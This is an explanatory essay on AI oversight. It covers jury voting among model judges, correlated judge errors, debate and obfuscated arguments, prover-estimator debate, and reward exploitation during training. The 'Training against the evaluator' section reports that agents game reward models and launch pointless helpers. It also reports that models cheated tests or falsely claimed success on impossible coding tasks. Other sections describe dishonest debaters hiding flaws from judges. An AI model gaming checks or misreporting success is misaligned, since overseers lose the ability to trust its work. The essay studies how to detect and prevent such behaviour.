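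| Levels | One report: success | Judgements needed | Three votes: success | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1 | 98% | 1 |
| 2 | 92% | 4 | 97.7% | 10 |
| 3 | 77% | 13 | 97.5% | 91 |
| 4 | 45% | 40 | 97.5% | 820 |

Errors therefore don't have to grow from level to level. Voting removes most of them before the next level uses the reports, and the success rate settles just below that of a single judge. Voting takes about twenty times as many judgements at four levels. If all judges of the same question share half their mistakes, success at four levels is at most about 66%.

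### A million moves without a mistake

The most striking evidence that errors can cancel comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

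Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt contained only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned one move and the new position. The system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next copy. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

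For the simplest case, in which the right answer competes with one wrong answer, they calculate the chance of getting every step right. Here p is the chance that a single vote is right, k is the required lead and s is the number of steps:

chance of success = (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

Suppose one vote in a thousand is wrong, roughly the rate found for short answers. Without voting, the chance of a perfect solution is almost zero. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, the chance is about 35%, and if it must lead by three, about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs slightly more votes per step.

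Voting works much worse on large pieces. Two long answers rarely agree in every detail, and a single error makes an answer useless. If each copy made 1,000 moves, with a 1% chance of error on each move, the cost formula implies that the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much as it would with one move per copy.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Every step is of the same kind and has exactly one right answer, so a program can count matching votes. The next copy of the model needs only the current position and the last move. On nearly every step, the right answer was by far the most likely one. Voting makes results worse when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a judge choosing between two answers is right only 40% of the time, waiting for a three-vote lead lowers the chance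 of the right answer to about 23%.

Even here, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, no more than one or two of the million steps should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The actual number was much higher, especially when the system tried to repair badly formatted answers. Meyerson and colleagues reduced it by discarding badly formatted answers and very long ones, which were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. In the sample wrong answers for that step, the model misidentified the top disk on a peg.

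They also tried a more general version on multiplication. Agents proposed ways to split a problem, voted on the proposals and then voted on the answers. With enough votes, they solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. People don't have to supply the split in this version, though multiplication also has one right answer at every step.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

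Evaluators of real work share far more of their errors. Kong and colleagues' proof verifier accepted 23% of flawed proofs after one reading and 15% when it had to approve them in all eight readings. If each reading had independently had a 23% chance of accepting a flawed proof, fewer than 1 in 100,000 would have passed all eight. The extra readings caught some flawed proofs, but the verifier mostly repeated its mistakes.

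Using different models should help more, but perhaps less than one would hope. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so they corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would choose the same answer about 81% of the time. If they instead choose the same answer 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

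Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which also seemed to hold for a few models with a different internal design. Goel and colleagues warn that the models in a jury may therefore be less independent than they look.

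Similarity also affected judging when nine models assessed whether written answers from 39 models were right, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as an agent is therefore likely to approve them.

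All of this evidence is correlational. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so the evidence doesn't show how similar two models' verdicts on a novel would be. But the trend is bad for recursive reward modeling, because people would depend on helpers most when the models are most capable.

Another of Goel and colleagues' experiments is more encouraging. They trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Averaged over 15 tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to about 82.5%, passing the smaller models' accuracy of about 79%. Errors therefore shrank from one level to the next, as condition 5 requires. The gains were greatest where the two models had made different mistakes, so this correction may weaken if models continue to grow more alike. The experiment also covered only one step, and the smaller models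 had learned from correct answers.

### Judging one step of an argument

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each person sees only one step of it. The arguments supported claims about film reviews, and some of the claims were false. Each participant judged whether a single step was plausible, without seeing the review or the other steps. An argument for a false claim should contain at least one implausible step.

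When people judged the main claims without supporting arguments, they did no better than chance. They did better than chance with either one or two layers of supporting claims. So people can learn something about a whole argument from judgements that are each based on only a fragment of it. But the arguments were short, and Ought cautions that the trial had methodological limitations.

If one implausible step is enough to reject an argument, longer arguments give people more chances to catch a false claim but also more chances to reject a true one. If people wrongly object to 10% of sound steps, they would reject about 65% of sound ten-step arguments. They could demand stronger objections before rejecting an argument, but a dishonest writer could exploit this by making every step look only slightly doubtful.

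### A flaw that nobody can find

Something like this happened in debates between people. In a debate, one side defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a judge who could not settle the question alone decides who wins. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had fixed other problems with the rules of debate but had no fix for this one, and thought it might seriously limit iterated amplification as well.

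A standard example uses a very large number, x, that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater, Alice, claims that x is prime. She splits the possible factors, which need only be checked up to the square root of x, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor.

Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know from the quick test that one of her ten claims must be false, but neither knows which. If Bob has to choose one to attack, he has a one-in-ten chance of picking the range that contains the error. Alice then splits that range into ten, and he has to guess again. After three rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a thousand, so the judge usually ends up seeing a small claim that is true.

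This is worse than a wrong partial verdict, because every verdict the judge gives may be right, and more judges would give the same verdicts. A helper that has to point to a specific flaw would fail as Bob did, even if it had good reason to believe the argument as a whole was wrong.

One solution is to make Alice write out her entire argument in steps that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short for an AI system can become far too long to write out this way. Debaters split arguments and follow only one branch to avoid this.

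### Estimating instead of pointing

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw. The debate works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
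4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities show that his earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if they show the opposite. The last round uses the person's judgement instead of Bob's new probabilities.

In the example of the large number, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice can't do better, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Whichever range she picks, Bob will probably be off by only 10 percentage points, and by only about one point after that range is split again. So Alice earns very little from an argument whose flaw even she can't find.

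The same idea applies to the 20 verdicts. If a judge is 95% sure of each step in a 20-step argument and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 36% sure that all the steps are right, but may still feel entitled to accept the argument. Bob's task is to keep track of doubts like these.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold his own on average, using not too much more computation than Alice, even when she obfuscates. An honest Alice can also win, but this depends on further assumptions. She must be able to answer every subquestion in her own argument correctly. Her argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. They measure this with a number, ρ:

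chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim changes

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most studies favour it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. The paper's calculation gives ρ = 4, however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all of its 20 subclaims, one false subclaim is enough to overturn it. If it is equally likely to be any of them, each has a 5% chance of being false, while the conclusion is certain to be false, so ρ = 20.

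A correct argument of this kind can lose because Bob can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because they think an argument deserves suspicion if it depends on many uncertain judgements all being exactly right. In software, Alice could supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for her code survives if a few are misleading. A mathematician with a long, delicate proof can't add this kind of redundancy, so a correct proof can still lose unless a program can verify every step.

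The number of subclaims at each level, q, also has to be small, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. His computation grows in proportion to q × 2³ᑫ, which is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and over 10 billion for ten. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice also shrinks as the argument gets deeper. It is at least 1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 with ρ = 4 but 1/160,000 with ρ = 20, so the training signal would be very faint.

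The guarantee is a theorem about debaters that have settled on the best available strategies, and real training may not reach that point. It also assumes that the person's final judgements are correct, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt for research on AI safety. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the original main theorem that came from the definition of stability. The method reduces the problem of obfuscated arguments for some questions, but the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to recursive reward modeling, because the helpers there report to a person who combines their reports informally, without Bob's carefully calculated probabilities.

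### Training against the evaluator

The errors described so far exist before training begins. During training, an agent also searches for more of them, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone, because it repeats whatever earned a high score.

A rare evaluator error can spread quickly during training. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts use a trick that the evaluator accepts 95% of the time, while it accepts honest attempts 50% of the time because the task is hard. If each round of training weights each kind of attempt by its acceptance rate, the odds that an attempt uses the trick grow by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 per round. The trick appears in 20% of attempts after five rounds and 86% after ten, even though a test of the evaluator before training would have found a problem with only 1% of attempts.

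Leike and colleagues describe this happening in an early experiment with Atari games. Researchers stopped updating a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The scores it gave the agent kept rising while the agent's real score in the game collapsed. More feedback during training can close such loopholes, as it did for the *Hero* agent, but it can't close a loophole that neither people nor their helpers can see.

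Newer agents exploit their rewards too. Gandhi and colleagues' agents, for example, launched many helpers on pointless tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two recent models on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Because honest work couldn't succeed on these tasks, the figures don't measure how often the models cheat on ordinary ones. But they show that capable models may try to satisfy the check when they can't do the work, which matters because people need helpers for the hardest tasks.

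Exploitation also undermines voting. Three judges might have quite different blind spots before training, but an agent rewarded for persuading the majority will learn to make the mistakes that at least two of them miss. The judges can then make the same errors on the agent's work, even if their errors were independent on ordinary work. Measuring their independence before training would not reveal this.

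### What is missing from the list

Voting and probability estimates don't help with an aspect that nobody checks. To address this, Leike and colleagues propose having one agent draft a list of things to check and another suggest what the list leaves out.

There is good reason to think people could train such a critic, since an omission is often easy to recognise once somebody names it. A person who never thought of checking whether a novel's chapters contradict each other can see at once that the check matters. But the list may still be incomplete when the critic has no more suggestions, and if one model writes the list and a copy of it acts as critic, both may overlook the same things.

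Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to parts of this proposal. In Naik and colleagues' test on data science competitions, an AI reviewer helped the agent more when the reviewer could add criteria to a fixed list. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to write criteria that gave successful attempts higher scores than failed ones. Neither experiment had one agent search another's list for omissions, and in both, the AI learned what to check from attempts whose success could be measured independently. Leike and colleagues also suggest judging a list by its real-world results, which works only if those results come soon enough.

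Researchers could test the critic directly on work that experts know how to judge. They could take a list of checks that experts consider complete, remove several, and see whether the critic identifies what is missing. They could then train one agent with the shortened list and another with the critic's additions, and have the experts look for faults in the areas the shortened list doesn't cover. The training comparison matters more, because an agent in training may find gaps that were also in the experts' list.
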